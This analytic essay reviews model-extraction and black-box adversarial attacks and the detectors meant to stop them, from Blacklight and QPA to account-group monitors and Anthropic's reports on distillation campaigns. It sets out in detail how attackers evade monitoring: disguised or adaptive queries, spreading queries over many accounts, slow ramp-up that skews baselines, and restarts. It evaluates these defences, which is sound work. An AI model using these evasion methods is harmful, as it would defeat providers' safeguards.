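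PRADA's zeros are weak evidence about generated pictures, because a batch of 50 is presumably too small for its test to run. Yang and colleagues also tried batches of 500, but only with the older data-free attacks. PRADA did worse than chance in that test, flagging 13% to 32% of attack batches and 34% of harmless ones.

SEAT compares images with one another, so it detects little when the images are dissimilar. FDINet measures how far the features the target model computes for the images deviate from those of the model's training data, and it works much better. At these rates, SEAT would probably miss a run of 5,000 queries, while FDINet would probably catch it within the first few hundred. The runs of 30, 50 and 130 queries could finish before either method had enough batches to detect them.

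Detection also depends on whether the attacker adapts to the target's answers. Thesia and Suthar search for pictures that the target is unsure about, and use each answer to decide where to look next. Their pictures look natural, but the sequence drifts. Their detector checks whether successive steps between pictures, measured in the target's internal features, point the same way. In their CIFAR-10 test, the attack's success fell from 84.9% to 61.2% with PRADA, to 41.2% with the drift check alone, and to 21.6% with the drift check and a second test combined.

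In normal traffic, independent pictures should score about −½ on the drift check, rather than about zero as the paper assumes, because each picture ends one step and begins the next. The gap between customers' and attackers' scores would therefore be wider than the paper assumes, except for customers whose pictures change gradually, such as those from a car driving towards a sign.

Shi and colleagues choose their pictures before they see any answers, so neither a drift check nor a test for scores that depend on earlier ones would find anything in their queries. *Stealix* is an intermediate case, since its prompts evolve with the answers. Blacklight was built to find noisy near-copies like the more than 60,000 that Ye and colleagues use for CIFAR-10. Without these copies, their substitute's accuracy fell by 13 points, so an attacker with few generated pictures faces a trade-off between a good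 substitute and inconspicuous queries.

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends several defences, including monitoring query patterns in a way adapted to how the attacker queries. When the attacker sends a fixed set of dissimilar images, the most promising pattern to look for is that they all come from a generator.

### Recognising generated pictures

Image generators build large pictures from smaller internal representations, and the enlargement leaves faint irregularities, called artefacts, that cameras don't produce. Yang and colleagues designed Model-Guardian to find them. A detector trained directly on pictures tends to learn what the pictures show and then fails on pictures from other generators. Model-Guardian therefore passes each picture through a network trained to recognise generated pictures, and calculates how sensitive the network's output is to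 each pixel. The resulting map keeps the artefacts but little of what the picture shows.

Three classifiers, each trained on pictures from a different generator, examine the map, and Model-Guardian flags the picture if any of them does. It caught 94.9% of single pictures from the seven older data-free attacks and wrongly flagged 4.1% of real ones. With ordinary pictures as input instead of the maps, it caught 72.5% and wrongly flagged 8.0%.

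The test on diffusion models covered six early systems, including the first versions of Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, and one of them had also been used to generate training pictures. Newer generators may leave fewer or different artefacts. It is also unclear how many artefacts remain when an attacker shrinks a picture from 512 pixels across to 32, as Shi and colleagues do for CIFAR-10.

Detecting generated images is useful only if the provider uses the result to hinder the attacker. Model-Guardian cuts off an account only after 50,000 queries, and only if it has flagged more than half of them. Yang and colleagues chose this high threshold to avoid cutting off honest customers. The 5,000-query extraction would finish long before that, but the transfer attack would lose access a third of the way through its 150,000 queries.

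In the meantime, Model-Guardian distorts the soft labels for flagged pictures. It adds the same amount (0.5 in most tests) to every class's score and rescales the scores to add up to 1. With ten classes, a top score of 90% becomes 23%, while the others average 8.5%. This distortion alone reduced the accuracy of DisGUIDE's copy from 94.0% to 61.2%. But the order of the classes stays the same, so the distortion doesn't affect customers who only want the top class or attackers who use only hard labels. The hard-label version of Shi and colleagues' extraction would get the same 5,000 answers with or without Model-Guardian.

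As a simpler check, Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, whether pictures were synthetic. It recognised about half of the generated ones. They don't report how often it wrongly flagged real pictures, so the result is hard to use. If it flagged 1% of real pictures, about nine queries would be enough to raise an alarm with a one-in-a-million false alarm rate. If it flagged half of them, its answers wouldn't help distinguish generated pictures from real ones.

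They conclude that the attacker can get around such a check by generating more pictures. This is true if the provider only refuses to label flagged pictures. If the provider instead counts flags for each account, generating more pictures gives it more evidence.

### Customers who send generated pictures

Yang and colleagues assume that honest customers send real photographs. This becomes less true as more people use image generators. For example, a photo site's moderation service will receive generated pictures because ordinary users post them.

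A moderate share of generated pictures wouldn't make detection much slower if it were the same for everyone. Suppose the detector flags 95% of generated pictures and 4% of real ones, and the attacker sends only generated ones. Detection with one-in-a-million false alarms then takes at least this many queries on average:

| Share of generated pictures in every customer's traffic | Attack queries needed |
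|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 10% | 8 |
| 50% | 27 |
| 90% | about 315 |

Even at 90%, the provider could catch an extraction of 5,000 queries early on, although one of 30 queries would usually get through.

But a website for AI-generated art might also send almost nothing but generated pictures, and an artefact detector can't distinguish such a customer from the attacker. Khilar's limit of α/π for groups of accounts also applies to single accounts, where π is the share of honest accounts that send only generated pictures and otherwise look like the attacker. A detector that wrongly flags at most 0.1% of honest accounts has at most a 10% chance of catching the attacker if π is 1%, and at most a 2% chance if π is 5%.

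The attacker still has to look like such a customer in other ways. Shi and colleagues send equal numbers of pictures from every class the target knows, all made from the same short prompt. People who post AI art have favourite subjects and styles, and many of their pictures would fit none of the target's classes. A provider could measure these differences without deciding whether any single picture was generated.

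## Why few queries and undetected queries are not the same thing

The fourth premise is that an attack that needs few queries goes undetected. If so, detectors should miss most short attacks and catch most long ones.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) ran six standard attacks against Blacklight, which compares fine pixel patterns across all accounts, and PIHA, which compares coarser colour patterns. They ended each run at the first refused query, so any attack that succeeded had gone undetected. Two of the attacks cover all four combinations of few or many queries, detected or undetected. The Square Attack, which changes random square patches of a picture and uses soft labels to keep the changes that help, can succeed within a few queries. NES typically needs thousands on larger pictures.

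| | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Few queries | Square Attack on CIFAR-10, against Blacklight: no attack succeeded | Square Attack on CIFAR-10, against PIHA: 29% succeeded, after about 3 queries |
| Many queries | NES on a face classifier, against Blacklight: no attack succeeded | NES on a face classifier, against PIHA: 39% succeeded, after about 7,900 queries |

The number of queries an attack needs can't explain the difference between the columns, because each row shows one attack on one classifier and only the detector changes.

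Detection also depends on the detector's threshold. By default, PIHA flags a picture only if about 95% of its pattern matches an earlier one. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) lowered this to 80%. PIHA then flagged 92% of NES's queries to the face classifier, catching the first after ten queries on average. It wrongly flagged 0.08% of harmless pictures.

They also measured how many of each attack's queries the two detectors flagged on ImageNet:

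| Attack | Queries needed without a detector | Flagged by Blacklight | Flagged by PIHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 346 | 98% | 98% |
| SurFree | 645 | 5% | 6% |
| Boundary Attack | 6,468 | 3% | 35% |
| HopSkipJump | 13,237 | 95% | 95% |
| NES | 14,324 | 98% | 90% |
| QEBA | 15,425 | 94% | 95% |

The Square Attack and SurFree need the fewest queries, but Blacklight flagged nearly all of one attack's queries and hardly any of the other's. It also flagged a surprisingly low share of the Boundary Attack's queries. Blacklight's developers measured more than 60%, but they used a targeted version of the attack, while this test used an untargeted one.

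### Short attacks that refine one picture

An attack that refines one picture in three queries sends at least two similar versions of it, which in principle is enough for Blacklight to detect the attack. Li and colleagues, who developed Blacklight, argue that every query-based attack must send similar queries because its final picture has to stay close to the original. Whether Blacklight flags the pair depends on how much the versions differ. The closest evidence is their simulation of an attacker with perfect information, in which Blacklight missed about one in five of the attacks that averaged three queries but caught all of those that used another standard method.

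The 2022 paper on BASES, an attack that uses the target's answers to reweight public models, does not test the attack against a detector. But in one run, the attack succeeded for 96% of pictures overall and for 54% on the first query. A detector that refused every version of a picture after the first would therefore have lowered the success rate only to 54%.

Disguising the queries can change an attack's outcome without changing the number of queries. When Feng and colleagues applied a simple disguise to each picture, the Square Attack's success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% to 33%, using two queries on average. The disguise barely helped the other five attacks, because it also made the classifier's answers less useful to them.

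*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026) gives the clearest comparison. It reports tests of two variants of the attack against Blacklight, each with and without a modification meant to make the queries less alike. The tests targeted a vision transformer and allowed at most 100 queries per image.

| Version | Detected | Succeeded | Average queries when successful |
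|---|---|---|---|
| First variant, unmodified | 78% | 22% | 11 |
| First variant, modified | 0% | 41% | 39 |
| Second variant, unmodified | 76.5% | 24.5% | 17 |
| Second variant, modified | 0% | 43% | 40 |

The modified attacks went undetected, even though their successful runs took two to four times as many queries. Over half of the modified attacks still failed, presumably because they reached the 100-query limit. With 200 pictures per test, a measured detection rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

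Six other attacks ran under the same limit of 100 queries. Blacklight detected five of them every time and the sixth 95% of the time. Detection took an average of 2 to 11 queries, depending on the attack.

### A single finished picture

A transfer attack that sends only its finished picture gives a stateful detector no sequence to examine. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2026), Ali, Azad and colleagues found a similar problem on a small scale when they ran the Square Attack against AdvQDet, a detector that compares pictures using a specially trained version of CLIP's image encoder. The attack succeeded on 4.5% of pictures, and each success came on the first query. They count this as a weakness of the classifier, because no stateful detector is designed to stop an attack that succeeds on its first query.

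The detectors' developers knew about the gap. Li and colleagues left transfer attacks to other defences, partly because these attacks rarely succeeded at the time. They also pointed out that a provider can train its classifier on adversarial examples made with other models. Transfer attacks have since become much more successful, even against commercial multimodal models. Ali and colleagues note that nobody has systematically tested stateful detectors against them.

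A detector that stores queries from all users together may still have an earlier query to compare with the attacker's. If another user has uploaded the same war-film frame that day, the attacker's altered frame could match it, and Blacklight would refuse the altered frame. But Blacklight would also refuse an honest user's copy of the frame for the same reason.

Failed attempts also leave other evidence. Suppose an attacker prepares 100 different violent pictures offline, and the moderation filter is as easy to fool as the classifier in the BASES test. The filter would flag about 46 of the pictures as violent. That many flags would make the account conspicuous without a stateful detector, even if no two pictures looked alike.

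### Long attacks that get past detectors

Feng and colleagues also built versions of the six attacks that adapt to a detector's refusals. The next table shows their results against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, with 100 pictures per attack.

| Attack | Success, standard version | Success, adaptive version | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 0% | 81% | 145 |
| Square Attack | 0% | 93% | 218 |
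| QEBA | 0% | 98% | 1,294 |
| NES | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 82% | 1,615 |
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 98% | 3,302 |

Four of the six attacks averaged over a thousand queries. Avoiding detection often takes more queries. NES, for example, needed about 900 without a detector and 1,540 against Blacklight on the same task. The increase can be much larger on bigger pictures. The adaptive HopSkipJump attack averaged 27,620 queries on ImageNet and succeeded on only half the pictures.

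These attacks are not entirely undetected, because they need some refusals in order to adapt. Li, Zhang and colleagues recorded an adaptive NES attack on ImageNet that succeeded against Blacklight after 3,075 queries. Blacklight let 97.4% of the queries through and refused about 80. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a customer who sent the same number of harmless pictures would get about three refusals. Blacklight doesn't count refusals by account, but a provider could, and an account with 80 would stand out. If the attacker spread the queries across 80 accounts, each would have about one refusal in 38 queries. At the same false-positive rate, about 4% of honest customers who sent 38 queries would also have at least one refusal.

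Simple changes to Blacklight did not help much. Feng and colleagues made it more sensitive, which raised its false-positive rate on about a million images from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every adaptive attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they combined Blacklight with PIHA, the attacks still succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time.

The same thing happened with text. Blacklight reduced the success rate of a standard attack on a film-review classifier from 100% to 0%, but a preliminary adaptive version of the attack brought it back to 78%. The adaptive attack changed a fifth of the words on average, so a human reader might well notice.

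### Detectors for which the count matters

The fourth premise works best against a detector with a separate store for each account. The detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner, for example, cannot flag an account's first 50 queries. Feng and colleagues ran the standard attacks against it on CIFAR-10, moving to a new account after each ban, and all six succeeded on at least 98% of pictures:

| Attack | Average queries | Accounts |
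|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 67 | 2 |
| SurFree | 146 | 3 |
| Boundary Attack | 680 | 14 |
| NES | 861 | 18 |
| QEBA | 948 | 19 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,063 | 21 |

These figures include about 50 queries and one account used to find out what kind of detector was in place, so the Square Attack itself took only about 17 queries on average, few enough to run from one account without raising an alarm. The standard Square Attack never got past Blacklight, because Blacklight usually flags the attack's second query.

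Here the attacker needs roughly one account for every 50 queries, so a more efficient attack needs fewer accounts. A provider could make the detector act on fewer than 50 similar queries, but Feng and colleagues expect this to cause far more false alarms. If accounts were expensive or hard to open, the less efficient attacks would be much less attractive, but the Square Attack would hardly be affected.

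The number of queries also matters for newer detectors that wait for more evidence than Blacklight does. Query Provenance Analysis (QPA) groups queries by linking each picture to the most similar earlier one. It then adds up the similarities within each group and looks for unusually high totals. A small neural network examines how the pictures in a suspicious group are linked, because an attack's queries tend to spread out from one picture and then move on to the next. QPA uses PIHA's picture comparison for most tasks, so the improvement comes from judging groups instead of pairs.

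| | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of standard attack queries flagged | 71% | 77% | 96% |
| Harmless queries flagged | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Queries before the first flag | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Success rate of adaptive attacks | 78% | 88% | 4% |
| Harmless video frames flagged | 32% | 24% | 0.2% |

Most of the figures are averages over six attacks and up to four classification tasks. Blacklight's 0.77% false positive rate comes almost entirely from one test on handwritten digits, where it flagged 13% of harmless pictures. In every other test the rate was at most 0.14%, so QPA's advantage on ordinary pictures is smaller than it looks from the averages. The difference on video frames is more convincing, because nearly identical harmless pictures are a known weakness of Blacklight.

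Attack queries made up 1% of the traffic in the main tests, and 98% of QPA's flags were correct. If attacks made up one in 10,000 queries, about one flag in five would be correct at the same detection and false-positive rates.

QPA is slower because it examines pictures only in groups of more than 15. Its worst results against adaptive attacks were on CIFAR-10, where the Square Attack succeeded on 20% of pictures and QEBA on 18%. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that these attacks sometimes finish within ten queries, before QPA has enough pictures to examine.

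The detector that Lee and colleagues published in June 2026 has a similar blind spot. It looks for drifting scores in runs of at least 15 similar pictures, so it would never examine a three-query attack. In a mixed stream of attack queries, ordinary pictures and camera stills, it reached these averages over five attacks:

| | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' detector, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% |
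| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 97% | 31% |
| Lee and colleagues' detector, ImageNet | 100% | 6% |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 91% | 42% |

The paper defines both rates as shares of the flagged queries, but then they would add up to 100%, and they don't. Lee and colleagues probably mean shares of the attack queries and of the harmless queries. If so, 6% is 150 times QPA's average false-positive rate, but the two aren't directly comparable because over a quarter of the harmless pictures here were camera stills.

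Lee and colleagues also tested adaptive versions of the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump against the first stage of their detector. Neither attack succeeded on any of 20 pictures from each dataset within 50,000 queries. But neither succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 either, although Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 98% and 82% there. The attacks in the newer test were apparently weaker, so their failure is only modest evidence that the new detector is robust.

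A provider could combine Blacklight with QPA, a slower detector. Blacklight would catch most short attacks that send near-copies, and QPA would catch most long attacks that adapt. The disguised two-query Square Attack might still get past both, because it got past Blacklight a third of the time and would be too short for QPA to examine. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and it would produce more false positives than either detector alone.

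### Tests of the newer detectors

In 2026, Ali and colleagues tested the detectors AdvQDet, QPA and GWAD. GWAD examines how similar the changes between successive queries are. Ali and colleagues say each detector's developers claimed complete robustness to the adaptive attacks of Feng and colleagues, but the QPA paper reports that those attacks succeeded 4% of the time.

GWAD did worst. Without being adapted to evade GWAD, the standard Square Attack, with up to 8,000 queries per picture, succeeded on 99.8% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures when ε was 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm, and GWAD flagged only 0.7% of the queries. With ε reduced to 0.01, the attack still succeeded on 63.8% of pictures, and GWAD flagged 8.7% of the queries.

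QPA's results in Ali and colleagues' tests depended heavily on how they measured the size of the change to each picture. Against QPA on 200 ImageNet pictures, the ℓ2 version of the Square Attack succeeded 1% of the time and the ℓ∞ version 32.5%. Li, Zhang and colleagues had tested QPA with the ℓ2 version. But they seem to have taken their success rates for adaptive attacks on Blacklight and PIHA from an earlier paper by Feng and colleagues, which used the ℓ∞ version, because the figures match exactly in all 36 cases outside the handwritten digits. The comparison for the Square Attack therefore probably makes QPA look better than it is.

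QPA flagged 98.1% of the queries in the ℓ∞ test, but a third of the attacks still succeeded. If each run had a limit of 700 queries, as in Ali and colleagues' other tests of this kind, the remaining 1.9% is about 13 queries. That is close to the number QPA lets through before it starts checking for attacks, so most of the successful attacks probably finished within those first queries. A stronger version of the Square Attack succeeded on 59.5% of pictures, and QPA flagged 17% of its queries. A new attack designed to make queries look less alike succeeded on 34.5% of pictures, and QPA flagged under 3% of its queries.

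Attackers can also start again after the provider clears its store of queries, which QPA does every 24 hours. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimated that an attacker who waited for each clearing would need 333 days for one picture, dividing the 6,721 queries of an average attack by the 20 that QPA allows before the first flag. Their estimate doesn't cover an attacker who starts a new attack each time and hopes for a quick success. In Ali and colleagues' tests, four restarts raised the standard Square Attack's success rate from 32.5% to 41.5%. The restarts failed on most of the pictures where the first run had failed. If each run had had an independent 32.5% chance of success on every picture, the rate would have reached 86%.

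AdvQDet was the hardest to get past. It flagged an adaptive Square Attack from the fourth query onwards, and none of those attacks succeeded. The new attack succeeded on 21% of pictures in one run and on 39% after nine restarts. With 21 restarts and the limit on changes nearly doubled, its success rate reached 75.5%. Randomly cropping each incoming picture reduced that rate to 49%.

Even the successful attacks on AdvQDet triggered many flags. In the first run, it flagged about 41% of the new attack's queries, or some 280 flags for a run that used all 700 queries. When AdvQDet flags a query, it withholds the classifier's answer and returns the stored answer for the most similar earlier picture. If the provider does nothing more, the attack may continue. Counting flags for each account as well could stop it early, unless the attacker spreads the queries over many accounts.

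AdvQDet also flags harmless pictures that look alike. At one of the two thresholds tested, it raised false alarms for 91% of the pictures of 30 km/h signs because they resembled signs of another class. At the stricter threshold, it still flagged 32% of them, along with 73% of the pictures of 80 km/h signs. AdvQDet responds to a flagged query with the stored answer for a similar picture, so an honest customer who sends a photograph of one speed limit sign may receive the label of another.

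## Copying language models through many accounts

Companies that copy language models send enormous numbers of queries, but they can spread them across many accounts so that each account sends relatively few. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on answers from its model Claude. Together they sent over 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account.

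The number of queries per account varied a lot around the average of 670. Moonshot sent 3.4 million queries through "hundreds" of accounts, so it averaged at least 3,400 per account. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the companies bought it from proxy services that resell it. One of these services ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with other customers' requests, so many of its accounts may have sent far fewer than 670 distillation queries.

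Khilar cites two more campaigns from a report that Anthropic published in September 2026:

| Campaign | Queries | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Moonshot alone | over 3.4 million | hundreds | at least 3,400 |
| Largest campaign, May to July 2026 | over 151 million | over 3,500 | about 43,000 |
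| Relay, over ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |

The largest campaign averaged several hundred queries per account per day, which a simple volume limit might have caught. The relay, a service that forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, averaged fewer than six per account per day. It sent about 56 queries per account in total, which would have been too few for PRADA's test.

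In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Khilar adds that these campaigns switch automatically to another means of access when one fails.

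Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate, and says AI companies routinely distil their own models, but it objects to competitors distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts and against its terms. An unnamed US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

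### How the known campaigns came to light

Anthropic traced the three campaigns mostly through evidence such as IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, rather than the content of the queries. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

The content of the prompts also helped Anthropic detect the copying. In its example, a single prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. In the campaign of 151 million queries, Anthropic could link the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt.

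These cases show that a campaign can be detected even when each account sends a modest number of queries. They are little help in estimating how often that happens, because nobody can count the campaigns that went unnoticed. Outsiders also can't check the attributions, since Anthropic has the logs.

Detecting a campaign may not end it quickly. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

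### Looking for accounts that move together

Khilar's experiments assume that the attacker has hidden all the links between accounts, so the provider has only the queries. The experiments use WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, treating each IP address as an account. Khilar developed several monitors on about a million queries from April 2023 to April 2024, then froze the designs and ran them once on 17 later, held-out weeks.

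Khilar replaced 50 of each week's ordinary accounts with 50 that worked together. The coordinated accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each, and none sent more than was typical for that week. In the simplest campaigns, the queries were maths questions from a public training dataset. Monitors that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of these campaigns in the development weeks.

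Khilar's most robust monitor looks for accounts that differ from ordinary traffic in the same way:

1. A small language model turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The monitor combines the lists for each account a and calculates how the result deviates from the traffic of the previous four weeks. This gives a vector yₐ, from which it subtracts the average deviation for the current week.
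2. For each pair of accounts, it calculates the cosine of the angle between their deviations, yₐ · y_b / (‖yₐ‖ ‖y_b‖). The cosine is close to 1 if both accounts deviate in the same direction, even if one deviates much less than the other.
3. It finds the group of accounts with the strongest common direction, using the leading eigenvector of the table of cosines.
4. It gives the group a score, log S(broad) − log S(fine). S measures how much more concentrated the group's queries are than independent ones, on the scale of whole topics and on the scale of near-copies. The score is high for accounts that share a topic but don't repeat one another.
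5. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than in about 99% of past weeks.

The cosine matters because an attacker can dilute each account's traffic with ordinary queries. If half of an account's queries are ordinary, its deviation becomes about half as long but still points towards maths. An earlier version of the monitor also used the length, and in the development weeks dilution reduced that version's detection rate from 85% to between 21% and 24%.

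The table shows how often three monitors caught each campaign in the 17 untouched weeks. The third monitor also uses only directions, but it scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score.

| Campaign | Length and direction | Direction only | Direction only, several groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths questions from a dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Half maths questions, half ordinary queries | 0% | 57% | 0% |
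| Real users' queries, half of them about maths | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Only the direction-only monitor still caught diluted campaigns. Its detection rate ranged from 50% to 96% when Khilar varied the campaign's queries, the language model and the number of accounts. The third monitor needs a higher threshold because the highest of 20 scores is often high by chance.

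In the development weeks, nearly all the accounts that the earlier monitor flagged belonged to the attacker. But they made up only 12% to 31% of the attacker's accounts, so banning them would leave most of the campaign running.

Attackers weakened all three monitors by starting slowly, which distorts the provider's reference data. When a campaign grew over eight weeks, the direction-only monitor's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the other two monitors' rates fell to 2% and 0%. Khilar considers this the most serious threat to all the monitors. The effect was larger than Khilar expected, and 74 of the 184 predictions written down before the experiments were wrong.

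### Honest groups and rare attackers

These monitors detect groups of accounts that concentrate on the same unusual topic, whether or not they are copying the model. A company testing a model might send it a standard set of maths problems from several accounts. In the development weeks, harmless groups of three or ten accounts doing this set off an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as a real campaign. In the untouched weeks, the direction-only monitor flagged all such tests from ten accounts and 34% of those from three. A provider that automatically cut off flagged groups would cut off some of its business customers.

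Detection was also easier in these experiments than it would be on a large service. The attacker's accounts made up 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts in most tests, but 50 accounts would be 0.05% of the accounts on a service with 100,000. Khilar found no monitor that could catch campaigns while keeping false alarms close to 1% when the attacker held 2.5% or less of the accounts.

When the attacker's accounts were a small share of the population, the earlier monitor missed them mostly because it couldn't find the right accounts to score. Khilar combined accounts from different weeks into populations of up to 10,000 and gave the monitor's scoring step the attacker's 50 accounts directly. Their score was above the threshold every time. But when the monitor had to find the group itself, it selected harmless groups instead, and it caught none of the campaigns at 10,000 accounts.

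A provider can find an attacker's accounts much more easily if it can link some of them by other means. Starting from 30% of the attacker's accounts, Khilar recovered 96% to 100% of them by looking for others that deviated in the same direction. This test used thresholds and a campaign size that a real provider wouldn't know in advance, but the approach fits how Anthropic found such campaigns, starting with metadata and payments.

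Real campaigns can also use many more than 50 accounts. Anthropic reported 24,000, which would be more than 2.5% of the accounts on any service with fewer than 960,000, although the share active in any one week would be lower.

Relays may be harder to detect than anything Khilar tested. Their queries come from real users, so they may exactly match ordinary traffic, which is very hard for other attackers to do. A relay might still differ, for example by mixing several people's conversations in one account. Khilar didn't simulate a relay and calls doing so the most important experiment left.

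The provider can also test a suspicious group by slowing down its accounts in randomly chosen weeks and watching whether similar work appears on other accounts. This could expose the automatic switching described in the US advisory. In Khilar's simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to unflagged accounts, but harmless teams that shared work in the same way also triggered it 82% to 98% of the time. Each test lasted 12 weeks.

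### How much the copies learned

An attacker who avoids detection gains little if the queries teach the copy nothing. Khilar therefore trained a very small language model, SmolLM2-360M, on the answers that each campaign would have collected. Before training it solved 3.5% of a set of school maths problems. After 3,000 queries, its score had risen by these amounts:

| Campaign | Gain in percentage points |
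|---|---|
| Maths questions from a dataset | 10.4 |
| Half maths questions, half ordinary queries | 7.6 |
| Maths questions rewritten to resemble users' queries | 4.4 |
| Real users' queries, half of them about maths | 2.2 |

Only the last two campaigns escaped every detector, and the better of them kept 42% of the gain from the simple campaign. The exact percentage means little, because a gain of 4.4 points is about 18 more correct answers out of 400, averaged over two training runs. The training answers also came from datasets and old logs, while a real attacker would train on the target's current answers.

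The model that rewrote the questions had only 1.5 billion parameters, which limited their quality. A classifier accepted just 395 of its 5,000 rewrites as plausible user queries. An attacker could probably do better with one of the much stronger models that are now easy to get.

A copying campaign can make much of its gain before even a fast alarm. The simple campaign sent 1,640 queries before its first weekly alarm, enough for a gain of 8.8 points, which is more than half of the 15.9 points from 10,000 queries. With a stricter rule that limited the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm to 1%, the earlier monitor took about three weeks to raise an alarm, and by then the gain was 12.7 points.

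Another small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained 9.8 points from 100 queries, and 900 queries added nothing further. Khilar's explanation is that the model could already solve such problems and only had to learn the expected form of answer. Natural-looking queries worked about as well as dataset questions, so disguising the queries barely reduced the attacker's gain. An attacker who spread 100 queries over 50 accounts would send two from each, and it's hard to see how a monitor like Khilar's could detect that. But an attacker whose model already has the skill has much less to gain from copying.

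### Copying with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries

The same question arises with larger models. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six extraction attacks and ten defences. The attacks used answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to train the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For four of them, the paper reports the copy's average accuracy on six standard tests at three query budgets:

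| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% |

SeqKD trains the copy directly on the target's answers. SODA uses the same queries and then also trains the copy to prefer the target's answers to its own. Model Leeching puts the queries into templates and keeps only the part of each reply that contains the answer. QEDKS starts from three questions and expands them with templates and follow-up questions. The other two attacks, LoRD and GAD, reached 57.4% and 55.8% with 1,000 queries.

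Liu and colleagues don't report how well the smaller model did before training, so their results don't show that 100 queries are enough to copy the model. The smaller model was already capable, and all four copies had similar scores after 100 queries, so they had probably changed little. With the paper's settings, SeqKD would adjust the model only three or four times on 100 answers.

The results for 10,000 queries also look odd. The similarity score between the SeqKD copy's answers and the target's fell from 0.34 at 1,000 queries to 0.14 at 10,000, and the share of repeated four-word sequences in the copy's answers rose from 12% to 46%. Training on more of the target's answers shouldn't normally make a model less like the target, so the training may have gone wrong.

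These results are therefore weak evidence about how many queries an attacker needs. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, states in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a copy's abilities depend partly on how many answers the attacker can obtain. Khilar's results with SmolLM2 fit this claim better, since the model's gain doubled between 1,000 and 10,000 queries.

Liu and colleagues also tested three query detectors, PRADA, SEAT and MMD, on the 1,000 queries sent by SeqKD and by QEDKS, in batches of 50. MMD measures how much the meanings of a batch of queries, taken as a group, differ from those of ordinary queries.

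| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Harmless batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

QEDKS and SeqKD sent the same number of queries, but MMD and SEAT easily detected only QEDKS. Its templates and follow-up questions all come from the same three starting points, while 80% of SeqKD's queries are real user prompts from a public chat log. SODA, LoRD and GAD send the same queries as SeqKD, so these detectors would miss them just as often. The table has no result for Model Leeching.

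The false-positive rates are close to useless because they come from only four harmless batches. PRADA's 25% comes from a single false alarm, and a detector with no false alarms in four batches could still have a true false-positive rate of 50%.

Three of the other defences in the benchmark alter the target's answers to make them less useful for training. The largest effect one of them had on accuracy was a drop from 63.3% to 59.8% for the QEDKS copy, in a separate experiment with other models. The same defence slightly improved the SODA copy.

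### Restricting access to the model's reasoning

By their own figures, AI companies have had more success withholding part of the output. Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is especially valuable for training a copy. In the campaigns Anthropic described in February, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

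In October 2026, Anthropic reported on new measures in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Early evidence suggested that the measures had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. According to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, the measures make it harder to obtain Claude's hidden reasoning through proxy networks and block attempts to extract it. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation.

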